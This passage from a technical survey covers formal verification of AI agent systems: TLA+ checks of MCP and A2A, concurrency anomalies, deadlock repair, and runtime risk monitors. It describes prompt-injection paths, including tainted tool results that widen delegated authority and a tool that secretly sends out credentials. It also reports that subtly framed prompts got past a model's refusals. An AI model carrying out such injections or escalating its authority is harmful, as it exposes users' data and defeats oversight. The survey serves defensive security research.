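The 2015 article also describes a kind of failure that the engineers couldn't find this way. A server slows down briefly, its clients time out and resend their requests, and the extra load slows the server further. No step violates the design, and the system still makes some progress, but customers can't use it. Brooker and Desai write in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that such failures are among the main causes of cloud outages and don't fit neatly into safety or liveness. AWS increasingly studies them by simulation, which can account for how long events take and how often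 they happen.

AWS has also worked on the problem of models that no longer match their systems. In 2023 it built PObserve, which compares logs from running systems with a model in P, a language that many of its engineers find easier than TLA+. If the logs contain a step that the model doesn't allow, either the system or the model is wrong. In the three-agent example, such a tool could have revealed that the publisher was posting from a cache missing from the model, provided the logs recorded it.

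### What the modeller had listed

| Case | What the modeller listed | What was new in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack graphs | Each exploit, with its condition and effect | Which exploits work together |
| DynamoDB | The steps of the design and the kinds of failure | An order of 35 steps that loses data |
| Chord | Seven kinds of event, including failures | Orders that break the ring for good, worked out partly by hand |
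| Web platform | Browser features and the attacker's powers | Three attacks, two of them through redirects |
| Needham-Schroeder | Three messages and the intruder's powers | A way to make A decrypt a message for the intruder |

The modeller's list is closest to the final attack in the first row, where every step was a known attack. In the other rows, most steps are ordinary events such as a redirect, a restart or a reply. Ordinary events are easier to list completely than exploits, because the modeller can list them from knowing how the system works rather than relying on what attackers have already done.

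But none of the searches in the table found an attack that used a kind of step its model didn't allow. The models had to include redirects and dishonest users before the searches could find attacks that used them.

A model of AI agents can use either a list of exploits or a list of powers. "A malicious email makes the agent forward the payroll file" is an exploit, and a search can only combine it with other exploits. "After reading outside text, the agent may make any tool call that its permissions allow" is a power. It covers forwarding the file and every other misuse of the same tools, but it will also produce more spurious counterexamples.

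### Searches that found nothing

These cases are well known because model checking found faults that experts had missed. Engineers seldom publish a search that finds no counterexample, so the cases don't show how often the method finds such faults. AWS (2023) reported more than 100 TLA+ models in its code repositories, which shows that its engineers consider the work worthwhile, but not how many of the models exposed a fault.

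Two of the searches above, on the early Alloy models of Chord and of Referer validation, found no faults, but richer models later exposed some. These cases don't show that such results are usually wrong, because both attracted attention only when somebody overturned them.

Intel's experience is more informative because it includes what happened after the checks. *Industrial Use of TLA+* quotes a report on a processor design that engineers checked before writing the detailed hardware description. Later testing and the finished chips revealed no errors in the cache coherence protocol. In the areas that the early checks covered, only one design error reached the finished chip. According to the report, this happened because the engineers had accepted an unfounded claim that the affected logic would never interact with certain protocols.

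## Model checks of AI agent protocols and coordination

Researchers now run searches like Lowe's on AI agents. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool called AgentThread to check five agent protocols, first one at a time and then in pairs. The five are MCP, A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which centres on verified identities, and the Agent Client Protocol (ACP-Client), which connects code editors to coding agents.

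Lowe's protocol had three messages, but an agent protocol is a long document with further rules in schemas, examples and code. Much of the work is therefore turning the text into a model.

### From specification text to a model

AgentThread works in six steps:

1. People collect the specification, schemas, examples and software for a protocol. If these disagree, the specification's rules outrank the schema, the schema outranks the code, and the code outranks the examples.
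2. A partly automated extractor picks out each clause that affects behavior, authority or trust. It records whom the clause applies to, where it stands in the text, and whether it is a "must", a "should" or a "may".
3. The clauses become typed records. A transition record says who acts, under what condition, and which variables change. A property record holds something to check.
4. A compiler turns the records into TLA+ actions and invariants.
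5. TLC checks each invariant in a separate run, because a single run would stop at the first violation.
6. Adapter code replays the counterexamples on real software where it can.

Validators reject a clause record if the text it cites is not in the document. People still have to collect the sources and write the adapters.

One MCP record covers a host that reads a local file after a tool result has entered the language model's context. Its condition is a call to the file tool, and its effect is to set the variable `local_file_read` to true. According to the record, the specification has no rule on this, so the formal model allows the call.

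If a clause has more than one reasonable reading, the compiler turns it into a nondeterministic choice between those readings. For example, if a clause about closing a session didn't say whether the session's credential stays valid, the model would allow both possibilities. A counterexample may depend on a reading that no developer adopted, so the team has a separate label for failures caused by ambiguity. Another label covers spurious counterexamples that come from the model itself.

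Every action belongs to one of three kinds:

| Kind | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Steps that the specification permits | A host calls a tool |
| Environment | Events without malice | A token expires |
| Adversary | Steps by an attacker | A tool result carries an instruction |

The adversary has the Dolev-Yao powers over messages and three more. It can put instructions into tool outputs, web pages or messages from other agents. It can forge or inflate the list of what a tool or agent can do. It can pass on more authority than it received.

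### Findings in single protocols

The team applied eleven checks to each of the five protocols, for a total of 55. Some test whether delegation can widen an agent's authority, whether sensitive operations need the user's consent, and whether every operation leaves an audit record.

| Protocol | Findings | Of these, confirmed by tests | Passed | Not applicable or not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
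| MCP | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| A2A | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| ANP | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| ACP | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ACP-Client | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 35 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

These totals are uncertain. The paper's summary of its software tests marks seven more of the 35 findings as confirmed, five for ACP-Client and two for ANP, so the number of confirmed findings may be 19. The paper also reports only 24 violated invariants for the five single-protocol models and does not explain how they relate to the 35 findings. Some findings may come from reading the clauses rather than from a counterexample.

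Most of the findings concern safeguards that a protocol lacks. Zheng and colleagues call a failed check a violation of the protocol only if the text contains a "must". If the text has a "should", the failure is a gap in following a recommendation. If the text has no rule at all, it is a gap in the design. They describe one counterexample of each type:

- **A recommendation.** An MCP session opens and closes, but its credential stays valid. This needs no attacker. The specification recommends limits on how long tokens last and has no rule about cancelling them.
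- **No rule.** One A2A agent delegates a capability to another. The adversary then passes it on beyond what the receiving agent was entitled to. A2A sets no limit on such further delegation.
- **A "must".** A compromised MCP tool returns text that becomes part of the system's control state. The specification requires servers to sanitize tool outputs, but the official software development kit (SDK), the library that developers build on, does not sanitize anything.

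Even a breach of a "must" can be hard to identify. Sanitizing a database query means escaping a known set of characters, but no such set exists for instructions in ordinary language, so a developer trying to obey the rule would have trouble telling when the text had been sanitized.

The most severe finding for a single protocol is that ACP-Client does not restrict where a coding agent can write files and makes asking the user for permission optional. Text in an untrusted code repository could therefore lead the agent to change security-sensitive files outside the project.

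### Replaying counterexamples on real software

Replaying a counterexample against the real SDK is a good way to find out whether it is spurious. The adapter maps each action in the trace to an SDK call. After each call, the test evaluates the invariant that TLC found violated.

Replay showed that at least one counterexample does not carry over to the real software. The MCP model violates a check on how sessions fail, but in the real software the underlying HTTP layer compensates. Nine other findings for MCP and A2A did carry over.

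Of the 80 tests, 64 cover the SDKs of the five protocols, 9 cover combinations of protocols, and 7 cover three official MCP servers. Some tests run the software and reach the bad state. Others only check that the code has no function, field or hook that could enforce the missing rule. The team reports the two types separately, which is sensible because an application built on the SDK might still include a safeguard that the SDK lacks.

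In the tests on the MCP servers, all eleven injection patterns came through unchanged, which shows that hostile text can reach a language model. Neither the tests nor the TLA+ models cover how often a language model would act on that text.

### Two protocols joined by a bridge

To check two protocols together, the team puts the actions of both into one model and adds actions for the bridge between them. The bridge might turn an MCP tool result into the input for an A2A task. The bridge has a finite set of capabilities, such as writing to the agent's context, reading files or using the network. It can take an action only if it has the capabilities that action needs, so every counterexample also shows which capabilities made it possible.

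The invariants for these combined models, which the paper calls obligations, require security to hold across the bridge: authority must not increase, outside text must not trigger privileged actions, and the audit trail must remain unbroken.

| Pair | Obligations | Counterexamples | Tests on software |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | none |
| MCP and MCP | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| MCP and ACP-Client | 6 | 4 | 5 |
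| A2A and ACP | 5 | 3 | none |
| MCP and ACP | 4 | 3 | none |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | none |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | none |
| A2A and A2A | 4 | 2 | none |
| Total | 43 | 30 | 9 |

The main example joins MCP to A2A. Its trace comes down to a few changes of state:

| Step | Tool output | Bridge | Receiving agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | clean | clean | as granted |
| The adversary alters a tool result | tainted | clean | as granted |
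| The bridge carries the result into A2A | tainted | tainted | as granted |
| The bridge delegates a task | tainted | tainted | more than granted |

The bridge lies outside the audit logs of both protocols, so neither log has a complete record of how the agent gained its authority.

The A2A model already had a counterexample in which authority grows beyond the original grant, and the MCP model already let hostile text through. The combined model adds a route from the hostile text to the expanded authority. Zheng and colleagues write that this failure is not visible in either protocol alone, which is true of the whole path but not of its two parts. The route matters to anyone who runs such a bridge, because an attacker who can only edit a web page might use it to affect what an agent is allowed to do. The team did not replay the failure on real software because that requires a bridge in actual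 use.

The figure of 30 out of 43 is hard to interpret as a failure rate. Of the 43 obligations, 31 test for an attack path across the bridge, and the other 12 are controls, which check, for instance, that the bridge doesn't create a false login. The paper does not report how many controls held. If all 12 did, then 30 of the 31 attack checks failed, and checks that nearly always fail give little help in deciding which pairs are safer.

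### An earlier paper by the same researchers

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, report similar results from three months earlier. They are the first two authors of the AgentThread paper.

| | *AgentRFC*, March 2026 | AgentThread, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-protocol checks | 5 protocols, 11 checks | 5 protocols, 11 checks |
| Findings | 33 | 35 |
| Tests on software | 42 | 80 |
| Combined models | 5 | 8 |
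| Violations in combined models | 20 of 21 | 30 of 43 |

Both papers use the same route from text to TLA+ to replay, the same three kinds of action, and most of the same checks. *AgentRFC* is almost certainly an earlier version of the other paper, although this is not stated in either paper. The two should count as one piece of evidence.

Their accounts of ANP differ. *AgentRFC* expands the name as "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and calls it the least mature of the five, with a minimal message format and vague rules for closing a session. The June paper expands it as "Agent Network Protocol", marks its message format and sessions as passing, and says it has the strongest built-in security of the five. Either the team switched to a different protocol or it worked from different documents. In both cases, the choice of source text changed the verdict before TLC ran a search.

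### What the modellers put in beforehand

Nobody on the team had to write out the MCP and A2A trace. But they did write the adversary's powers and the invariants, and these match closely:

| Power of the adversary | Invariant |
|---|---|
| Put instructions into tool outputs | Outside text never changes the system's instructions |
| Inflate the list of what an agent can do | Such lists need cryptographic proof of who issued them |
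| Pass on more authority than it received | Delegation never adds authority |

Zheng and Zhang print the last invariant. For any two different agents a and b, it requires

delegation[a][b] ⊆ original_caps[a]

which means that a can pass to b only what a was originally allowed to do. An adversary action that widens delegation breaks this in one step, unless the protocol has a rule that blocks the action. The search therefore establishes that A2A has no such rule. This is useful to know, but someone who read the specification and looked for a limit on delegation would also notice that it was missing.

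Lowe's intruder had less direct means of causing harm. It could intercept, decrypt and resend messages, and the search had to find a six-message sequence that resulted in an impersonation. A comparable model of A2A would let the adversary send any well-formed message and use the search to check whether authority can grow.

*AgentRFC* argues that keeping adversary actions separate answers the objection that the modeller inserted the attacker. The separation does show which traces require an attacker, and the trace in which an MCP credential outlives its session does not. However, the modeller still chooses what the attacker can do.

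Zheng and colleagues also based their bounds on known attacks, making them just large enough for the attack patterns they report. TLC searched up to 12 operations, and the single-protocol MCP model had three sessions, three tools and eight messages. They argue that larger bounds would mostly add symmetric repetitions. This is a reasonable defence of the counterexamples, but it doesn't show that the obligations that held would still hold under larger bounds. Some of the combined models also reduce the MCP side to one session or one tool result, so a failure that needs two sessions can't appear in them.

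The team combined protocols only in pairs. Combining three at a time would have multiplied the states and made it harder to tell which bridge was at fault. But the three-agent leak occurs only when all three agents are present, so if a reader, a summariser and a publisher each used a different protocol, the system could pass all three pairwise checks and would still leak.

The searches confirm and organize risks that security researchers already suspected. The paper opens with an attack that Snyk Labs had published in 2025, in which a web page fetched through one MCP server leads an agent to read a local file through another and send it out. The more original contribution may be the record of who is responsible for each safeguard. In 18 of the 32 gaps in responsibility, the specification assigns a duty but the SDK has no mechanism for carrying it out. No protocol makes anyone responsible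 for the security of a bridge. This suggests starting with the bridge when modelling a real deployment, since neither protocol's specification will describe it.

### Stale data without an attacker

Agents can also damage shared work even when every participant is honest. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) models agents that share a memory and a list of available tools. In each operation, the agent reads some of the memory and the list of tools, the language model generates its output, and then the agent commits its changes. In the TLA+ model, the agent may commit any value, so the result does not depend on predicting what a language model would write.

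One of the anomalies is "stale generation". TLC finds it with two agents, one memory cell and a trace of five states. In Khan's travel example, one agent books a flight while another changes the date of the trip for the user. With dates in place of the model's abstract values, the trace might run like this:

| Step | Shared date | Flight agent | User's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14 June | idle | idle |
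| Flight agent reads | 14 June | drafting for 14 June | idle |
| User's agent reads | 14 June | drafting for 14 June | preparing a change |
| User's agent commits | 21 June | drafting for 14 June | finished |
| Flight agent commits | 21 June | has booked 14 June | finished |

The predicate is true if one agent reads a cell, another writes a different value to it, and the first then commits. The shared-account overdraft follows the same pattern. The danger is greater with language models because generation takes seconds or minutes, which leaves much more time for the data to change.

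TLC shows that it isn't enough to guarantee that each agent reads the current value. In the trace above, 14 June was the correct date when the flight agent read it. The system also has to check the date again before the commit, or lock it while the agent is working.

The model also produces three other anomalies:

- **Phantom tool.** An agent plans to call a tool, and somebody removes the tool before the call.
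- **Causal cascade.** An agent relies on a result from an operation that the system later cancels, and nobody cancels the agent's own work.
- **Tool-effect reordering.** An agent issues two actions in one order and the system carries them out in the other.

A fifth anomaly, in which two copies of the memory disagree, cannot occur in this model because it has only one memory, so Khan had to treat it in a separate model.

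#### Patterns and harm

The anomalies are versions of ones that database researchers already knew, and Khan does not claim to have discovered new phenomena. Each predicate describes a known pattern of reads and writes, which may be harmless. An early definition of the causal cascade also matched cases where an agent read an initial value that no recorded operation had written, so Khan replaced it with a stricter one.

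An experiment measured how often stale generation matters. Khan took cases in which an agent had acted on stale data, gave the agent the fresh value, and looked at whether its decision changed:

| Agent's role | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Reviewer, who assesses a document | 43 of 43 |
| Engineer, who resolves a ticket | 18 of 33 |
| Editor, who writes a text | 0 of 100 |

A second language model judged whether a decision had changed, and a human coder agreed with it in 59 of 60 sampled cases. The editor wrote much the same text whatever it had read, so the anomaly did no harm in that case. A predicate that describes the loss, such as "the booking does not match the current date", would avoid many of these false alarms.

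The anomaly can occur only when agents can overwrite shared data. It appeared in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of 500 sessions without one. Khan also converted 600 of the 1,242 traces in MAST, a public collection of multi-agent traces, but the converter could not handle the formats of the rest. The anomaly appeared in none of the 600, few of which had the necessary structure. These results reflect how developers had arranged their agents more than how the agents behaved.

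Khan also reproduced a real case in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, where one update silently overwrote another. The project already had an open report of the bug, so the model check did not discover it, but the case shows that the pattern occurs in software people use.

Very small bounds are enough to find these traces, but completing a search can take far more computation. For one design, TLC completed a search of about 9.3 million states with two agents and three operations. With three agents and at least six operations, it visited more than 150 million states but reached its ten-minute limit before finishing.

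### Deadlocks in protocols that a language model wrote

In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) use the checker before the agents start work. Given a task description, a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, specifies the agents, locks and message channels the task needs. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, which translates into TLA+. TLC searches the result, and if it finds a counterexample, the language model edits the steps and TLC searches again.

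The unsafe conditions are the same for every task, so nobody has to think about how a particular task might go wrong. A state is unsafe if two agents hold the same lock, if all the agents are stuck, or if a lock is still held or a message is unread at the end.

Of 48 tasks, 30 passed on the first attempt and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Only four of the 16 hardest tasks passed on the first attempt. Deadlocks accounted for 20 of the 29 repair attempts.

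In one task, four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor write a survey paper. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps:

1. The analyst handles one request from each researcher and stops.
2. The reviewer asks one of the researchers for a revision.
3. That researcher sends the analyst a new request and waits for an answer.
4. The reviewer waits for the revision, and the editor waits for the reviewer.

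The language model changed the analyst so that it keeps answering until each researcher reports that the work is complete. A second repair fixed a similar early exit by the reviewer. TLC then searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

This is better evidence of discovery than the protocol checks. The deadlock predicate contains nothing about revisions or analysts, each step is ordinary, and 97 steps are far too many to plan in advance. But the faults were in designs that a language model had just written, so the method might not find as much in a system that people had already reviewed and used.

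#### From the checked design to the running agents

The repaired steps go into the agents' prompts. A monitor rejects any message or lock request not declared in the design. It does not enforce the order of steps, so an agent can still depart from the design that TLC checked.

Xia and colleagues ran 15 tasks with both the repaired and the unrepaired designs, for 270 runs in total. Deadlock or livelock, in which agents keep acting without making progress, occurred in 31.1% of runs with the unrepaired designs and 14.1% with the repaired ones. Agents still got stuck in repaired designs that had no reachable deadlock in the model, because the running agents could do things that the model did not allow.

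Testing can miss such faults. In one of these tasks, TLC found that a developer and a build agent could each hold a lock that the other needed. None of the nine runs with the faulty design ended in deadlock, although the agents completed fewer of their objectives when the researchers injected faults.

Some designs passed only after the model was simplified. In five of the 29 repair attempts, TLC had run out of time, and the fix was to allow fewer waiting messages or to simplify how agents retry after a failure. The simulated tasks kept the full retries. Six of the deadlocks had arisen because one agent stopped while another was still retrying, so removing retries from a model can remove the steps that lead to a deadlock. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that simplifying the model narrows what the check covers, and the repaired designs for these tasks improved the runs less consistently.

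The limit on waiting messages seems less of a problem. The default was three per channel, and the team also tried limits of five and seven on five of the hard tasks with the most channels. Four of those tasks passed at every limit, and the fifth always ran out of time.

### Reading the model from the workflow code

Models written by hand can have omissions, such as the missing summariser. *Agentproof* (2026) instead extracts the model from the software. Many agent frameworks store a workflow as a graph, with steps as nodes and permitted transitions as edges. The tool extracts this graph from four major frameworks, applies six structural checks, and tests rules about the order of steps. All 15 rules in its evaluation could be written in a small language with seven forms, and checks took less than a second even on graphs with 5,000 nodes.

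Automatic extraction keeps the model consistent with the declared workflow when engineers change the workflow. But a workflow graph records the allowed order of steps, so it can still omit things like the shared cache in the three-agent example.

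## Experiments on modelling how the agents behave

A model checker needs a rule for every step, and a language model doesn't come with one. Its next tool call depends on billions of parameters and all the text it has read, and the software usually picks the output partly at random. Khan avoided this problem by letting an agent commit any value to the shared memory. Other researchers have tried learning an agent's behavior from past runs, querying the language model during the search, or putting a neural network's equations into the formula.

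### Free choice

An agent has free choice in a model if it may take any action that its tools and permissions allow, with any arguments. For example, an agent that can send email may send anything in its local state to any address the tool accepts.

Suppose an office uses two agents. Agent A can open the payroll file, save documents to a shared folder and send email. Agent B can read the shared folder and send email. A state is unsafe if an outsider has received payroll data. The formal model leaves out why A opens the payroll file. A user may have asked for it, the language model may have misread a request, or an incoming email may have contained a prompt injection. The tool call is the same in each case, so the formal model needs no separate action for prompt injection.

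If the search finishes without reaching an unsafe state, the real agents can't reach one either. The model allows every tool call the real agents make, so any run of the real system, recorded using only the model's variables, is also a run of the model. The checker has already examined every state in that run. This holds whichever language model the agents use, so a company could switch to a new one, or rewrite its prompts, without repeating the check.

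The argument holds only if the model includes every tool, ordinary code enforces the permissions, and each action describes everything its tool does. Tool descriptions are a poor source for these action descriptions. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, cite research that found a mismatch between description and code in 10% to 13% of cases for MCP tools. In their own example, a tool described as providing a weather forecast also reads a credentials file and sends the contents out. The verdict also holds only within the bounds.

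If the model lets agents choose any permitted action, checking it cannot prove that they will finish a task, because they may choose to do nothing. Many useful systems also fail the check straight away. For example, agent A can leak payroll data in two calls, by opening the file and emailing it. This counterexample is correct about what A's permissions allow, but the language model behind A might never make those calls.

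### Refining the model after a false alarm

Counterexample-guided refinement is the standard way to remove spurious counterexamples. The engineer first checks a coarse model. If the checker returns a counterexample, the engineer compares it with the system in more detail. The process ends if the counterexample is real. Otherwise, the engineer uses it to identify which detail the model is missing, adds that detail and checks again.

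Suppose the office also has an email gateway, an ordinary program that blocks outgoing mail from any agent that has opened the payroll file. The first model does not include the gateway.

| Round | Counterexample | In the real system | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A opens the payroll file and emails it to an outsider | The gateway blocks the email | Add the gateway's record of who has opened the file |
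| 2 | A opens the file and saves a copy in the shared folder, and B reads the copy and emails it | The gateway has no record of B opening the file, so the email goes out | None, because the leak is real |

The first model used a single state for A holding the payroll data, whether or not the gateway had recorded it. In the real system, the gateway has always recorded it, so A cannot send the email. The counterexample continued as if the gateway had not. Adding the gateway's record to the model splits the state in two and removes the false counterexample.

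For ordinary programs, tools can carry out this whole loop automatically, because the code determines whether each step of a trace is possible. If the program has finitely many states, the loop must end, because there are a limited number of ways to split them.

A step that a language model takes is much harder to rule out. If an engineer replays a trace 100 times and the language model refuses every time, the 95% upper limit on the chance that it complies is still about 3%. The replays also cover only the engineer's wording, and an attacker can try others. Santra and colleagues built working exploits for ten flaws in publicly available agents. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, blocked the blunt attempts, but all ten exploits worked once the researchers framed the prompts more subtly. Discarding every trace that the language model first refused would therefore have discarded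 real attacks.

It is therefore safer to refine a model only with facts about ordinary code and to leave the language model's choices open. Some counterexamples that depend on its making a bad choice will then remain. For these, the engineers can remove a permission or try to estimate how likely the bad choice is.

### Learning behavior from past runs

A Markov chain is a finite set of states with a probability for each possible next state, which depends only on the current state. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro2Guard*, fit one to an agent's past runs and use it to intervene before harm happens:

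1. They collect traces of the agent at work.
2. They describe each moment in a trace by a few yes-or-no predicates, such as whether a fork is inside the microwave.
3. They count how often each state follows each other state and turn the counts into probabilities.
4. While the agent runs, a probabilistic model checker called PRISM computes the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state from the current one. If the chance exceeds a threshold, the tool stops the agent, alerts the user, or prompts the agent to reconsider.

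In one example, the unsafe state is a fork inside a microwave that is switched on. The chance of reaching this state is 0.04 at the start of a run and rises to 0.34 once the fork is in the microwave. With a threshold of 0.05, the tool intervenes at that point, before the agent switches the microwave on.

Unsafe transitions are rare in the traces, so some counts are zero. To avoid treating those transitions as impossible, the method adds a small constant α to each count:

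P(s → t) = (n(s, t) + α) / (n(s) + α · v(s))

Here n(s, t) is the number of times t followed s, n(s) is the number of observed steps out of s, and v(s) is the number of next states that the modeller considers valid.

#### Results in homes and on roads

The experiments covered a household robot and a self-driving car, both simulated. For the robot, Wang and Sun compared several settings with AgentSpec, an earlier tool that enforces fixed rules:

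| Setting | Runs that became unsafe | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| AgentSpec | 19.79% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent at a risk of 0.1 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop the agent at a risk of 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Ask the agent to reconsider at 0.1 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The paper reports early enforcement on up to 93.6% of unsafe tasks, which corresponds to the fall from 40.63% to 2.60%. At that setting the robot completed only about one task in ten. The paper also reports 80.4% completion for the version that asks the agent to reconsider, but this appears to be a share of the tasks the unprotected robot completed. Stopping at a risk of 0.5 did worse than AgentSpec on both measures.

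For the car, with a threshold of 0.3, the tool warned between 0.77 and 38.66 seconds before the violation in all seven scenarios. At 0.5 it also warned in all seven, but in one scenario the warning came only 0.01 seconds before the violation. At 0.7 it warned in one of the seven.

The perfect score at a threshold of 0.3 is less impressive than it looks, because the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the car. In one scenario, that threshold would set off an alarm for a nearly stationary car with no pedestrian or priority vehicle ahead, because the chain assigned it a 47% chance of collision.

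Wang and Sun left out agents that handle email, calendars and banking because, they argue, existing benchmarks make these agents' behavior too predictable to be a good test. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work for such agents.

#### What the statistical guarantee covers

The method comes with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. If p is the true chance of reaching an unsafe state and p̂ is the estimate from the chain, then with enough samples

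Pr(|p − p̂| > ε) ≤ δ

where the user chooses the error ε and the risk δ. In an example with ten states, an error of 0.05 and a risk of 0.01, one state has 400 observed steps out of it and needs about 1,087.

The guarantee covers only future runs whose tasks and environments are drawn from the same distribution as the sampled runs. It does not cover prompt injections, where an attacker chooses the input deliberately, or new tools, which change what the agent can do. Collecting more runs from the old distribution would not extend the guarantee to either case.

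Suppose the office has logged 1,000 steps taken after agent A opened the payroll file, and A never emailed the data to an outsider. The raw estimate of the probability of that step is zero. With α = 1 and four valid next states, it is 1/1,004, or about 0.1%. With α = 0.1, it is about 0.01%. This tenfold difference comes entirely from the choice of α. If the modeller did not consider the step valid, the estimate stays at zero. A free-choice search finds the leak regardless of how often it has happened before, provided the model contains the two tools.

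The chain also has no memory beyond its current state. A robot that put a fork in the microwave because somebody asked it to heat the fork is more dangerous than one that put it there while tidying, but a chain with only the fork and microwave predicates gives both the same risk. Wang and Sun fit a separate chain for each task or environment. This reduces the problem, but a new task has no chain.

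Even if the probability is accurate, a 5% limit per run would allow about 50 unsafe runs in every 1,000. For AI agents, a learned chain seems more useful for deciding which counterexamples to fix first than for declaring a system safe.

### Querying the language model at every state

Another approach uses the language model itself instead of a statistical summary of its behavior. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) takes the method described earlier for agents trained by trial and error and applies it to language models. Its tool converts each reachable state into a prompt and reads an action from the language model's answer. The probabilistic model checker Storm then computes the exact chance of harm.

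They tested five small language models on three tasks. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a 4 × 4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole. The agent moves in its chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The other two tasks are to drive a taxi without running out of fuel and to trade shares without going bankrupt.

| Task | Chance of harm with the language models | With an agent trained on the task |
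|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 0.96 to 0.98 for four, 0 for one | 0.18 |
| Taxi | 1 for three, 0 for two | 0 |
| Shares | 0.15 for one, 0 for three, one timed out | 0 |

The zero on Frozen Lake is Mistral's result. This agent is safe by the formula's definition, but it can never reach the frisbee, because it visits only four squares and the shortest route takes six moves. The counts of states and transitions fit an agent that always tries to move up and drifts along the top row forever.

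One of the zeros for the taxi is also doubtful. The language model gave two invalid answers, and the tool used a default action in their place, so the result applies to the language model and the default together.

Newer and larger language models would probably play better. The method's running time is a more lasting problem. One reasoning model took more than four hours on Frozen Lake, which has 17 states, and had not finished the shares example after five hours.

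The larger obstacle is that an office agent responds to its whole conversation, while the tool gives the language model only the current state. If each tool call can return five different results, there are about 9.8 million possible histories after ten calls. Querying the language model on each history, at one per second, would take 113 days.

Gross and colleagues also fix the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. The deployed agent may use a different seed and take an action the search never explored. Exploring every possible output would solve this, but the search would then come close to free choice.

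### Checking the neural network itself

For small networks, a solver can work on the equations that produce each decision. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) does this for several agents at once, each with a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next. The constraints for a run of k steps contain each network's equations k times, plus the rules of the environment. The environment can be nondeterministic, so a positive answer covers every wind or starting position the model allows.

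The team combines a fast method with an exact one. The fast method tracks only the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. In one of the paper's examples, two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes

y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y₂ = x₁ + x₂
new z = max(0, y₁ − y₂ + old z)

starting from z = 0. The question is whether z can exceed 2 after three steps. Since y₁ can be as high as 1 and y₂ as low as 0, the fast method lets z grow by 1 at each step and reach 3. It therefore answers "unknown". But y₁ can never be larger than y₂, because both depend on the same inputs, so z always stays at 0. The exact method keeps this connection and proves the claim. It is slower, so the team uses it only when the fast method fails, and uses the fast method's ranges to simplify its constraints.

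The networks in the experiments had one or two recurrent layers of 8 to 32 units. For a moon lander whose network had two layers of 32 units, checking the angle ten steps ahead took between 396 and 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for the previous best method. The multi-agent tests had two and four agents, each with two layers of eight units, and the checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

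Some proofs cover runs of any length. Hosseini and colleagues proved that one controller with two layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever, and the check finished within 12 seconds. For a controller with a single layer of 32 units, the check exceeded the 10,000-second limit on two of four versions of the question. They also proved that the question is undecidable in general when runs have no length limit.

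A recurrent layer of 32 units has about a thousand connections between its units, while the smallest language model that Gross and colleagues tested has 1.5 billion parameters. Equations for a model that large are far beyond what these experiments handled, so a search over office agents still has to leave the language model outside the formula.

### Models that language models write

Free choice removes the need to describe the language model, but somebody still has to describe the tools, files and rules. A language model could do some of this work. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had language models translate each plain-English plan into a model for the checker NuSMV and a formula requiring that the plan eventually reach its goal. Each fact becomes a yes-or-no variable, each action's precondition becomes a guard, and a variable called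 `stage` keeps the actions in order. The researchers compared the checker's verdicts with the known answers, and asked the language models to judge the same plans directly.

| Language model | Accuracy using the checker | No usable model | Accuracy judging directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.89% | 6.87% | 99.59% |
| GPT-4o | 52.06% | 34.61% | 80.37% |

The accuracy figures for the checker leave out plans that had no usable formal model. If those count as failures, GPT-5 was right on about 89% of plans. Both language models did better without the checker, because each translation is another chance to make a mistake. In several cases, GPT-5 wrote a formal model that passed the check without fully capturing the plan.

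These plans were also easy to model, since each is a fixed sequence of actions. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, set a harder task, which is to write TLA+ models of eleven real or machine-generated systems. The smallest has 175 lines of code, and the largest, the procedure by which the coordination service ZooKeeper elects a leader, has 5,360. Automatic tests measure four things:

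- **Syntax.** Whether the text is valid TLA+.
- **Execution.** How many of the model's actions TLC can reach and run without an error.
- **Conformance.** How well the model agrees with logs from the real system.
- **Invariants.** Whether the model satisfies the properties that the real system should have.

The best language models did well at modelling small systems such as a spinlock, which makes a thread wait in a loop until a resource is free. They did much worse on large ones such as implementations of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data in agreement. Few of the generated models matched their system in detail, but some reproduced known bugs.

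Both studies date from 2025, and newer language models would probably score higher. A newer language model wrote the designs in TraceFix, but those were for new systems, so they don't show how well it would model an existing system.

SysMoBench also makes the modelling easier by listing, for each task, the actions that the model must contain and the details it should leave out. A high score therefore wouldn't show that a language model can decide for itself that an apparently harmless summariser belongs in a security model.

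### Models extracted from source code

ACaM, a tool by Santra and colleagues, uses an agent's source code to record which tools the agent has, what each can read, write and send, and which files, variables or network connections link them. In the main example, a news tool stores its access token in a shared variable, and another tool sends that whole variable to a service that keeps user preferences, though each tool seems harmless alone. The shared variable plays the same role as the shared cache in the three-agent leak, but ACaM finds it without anyone having to remember to include it.

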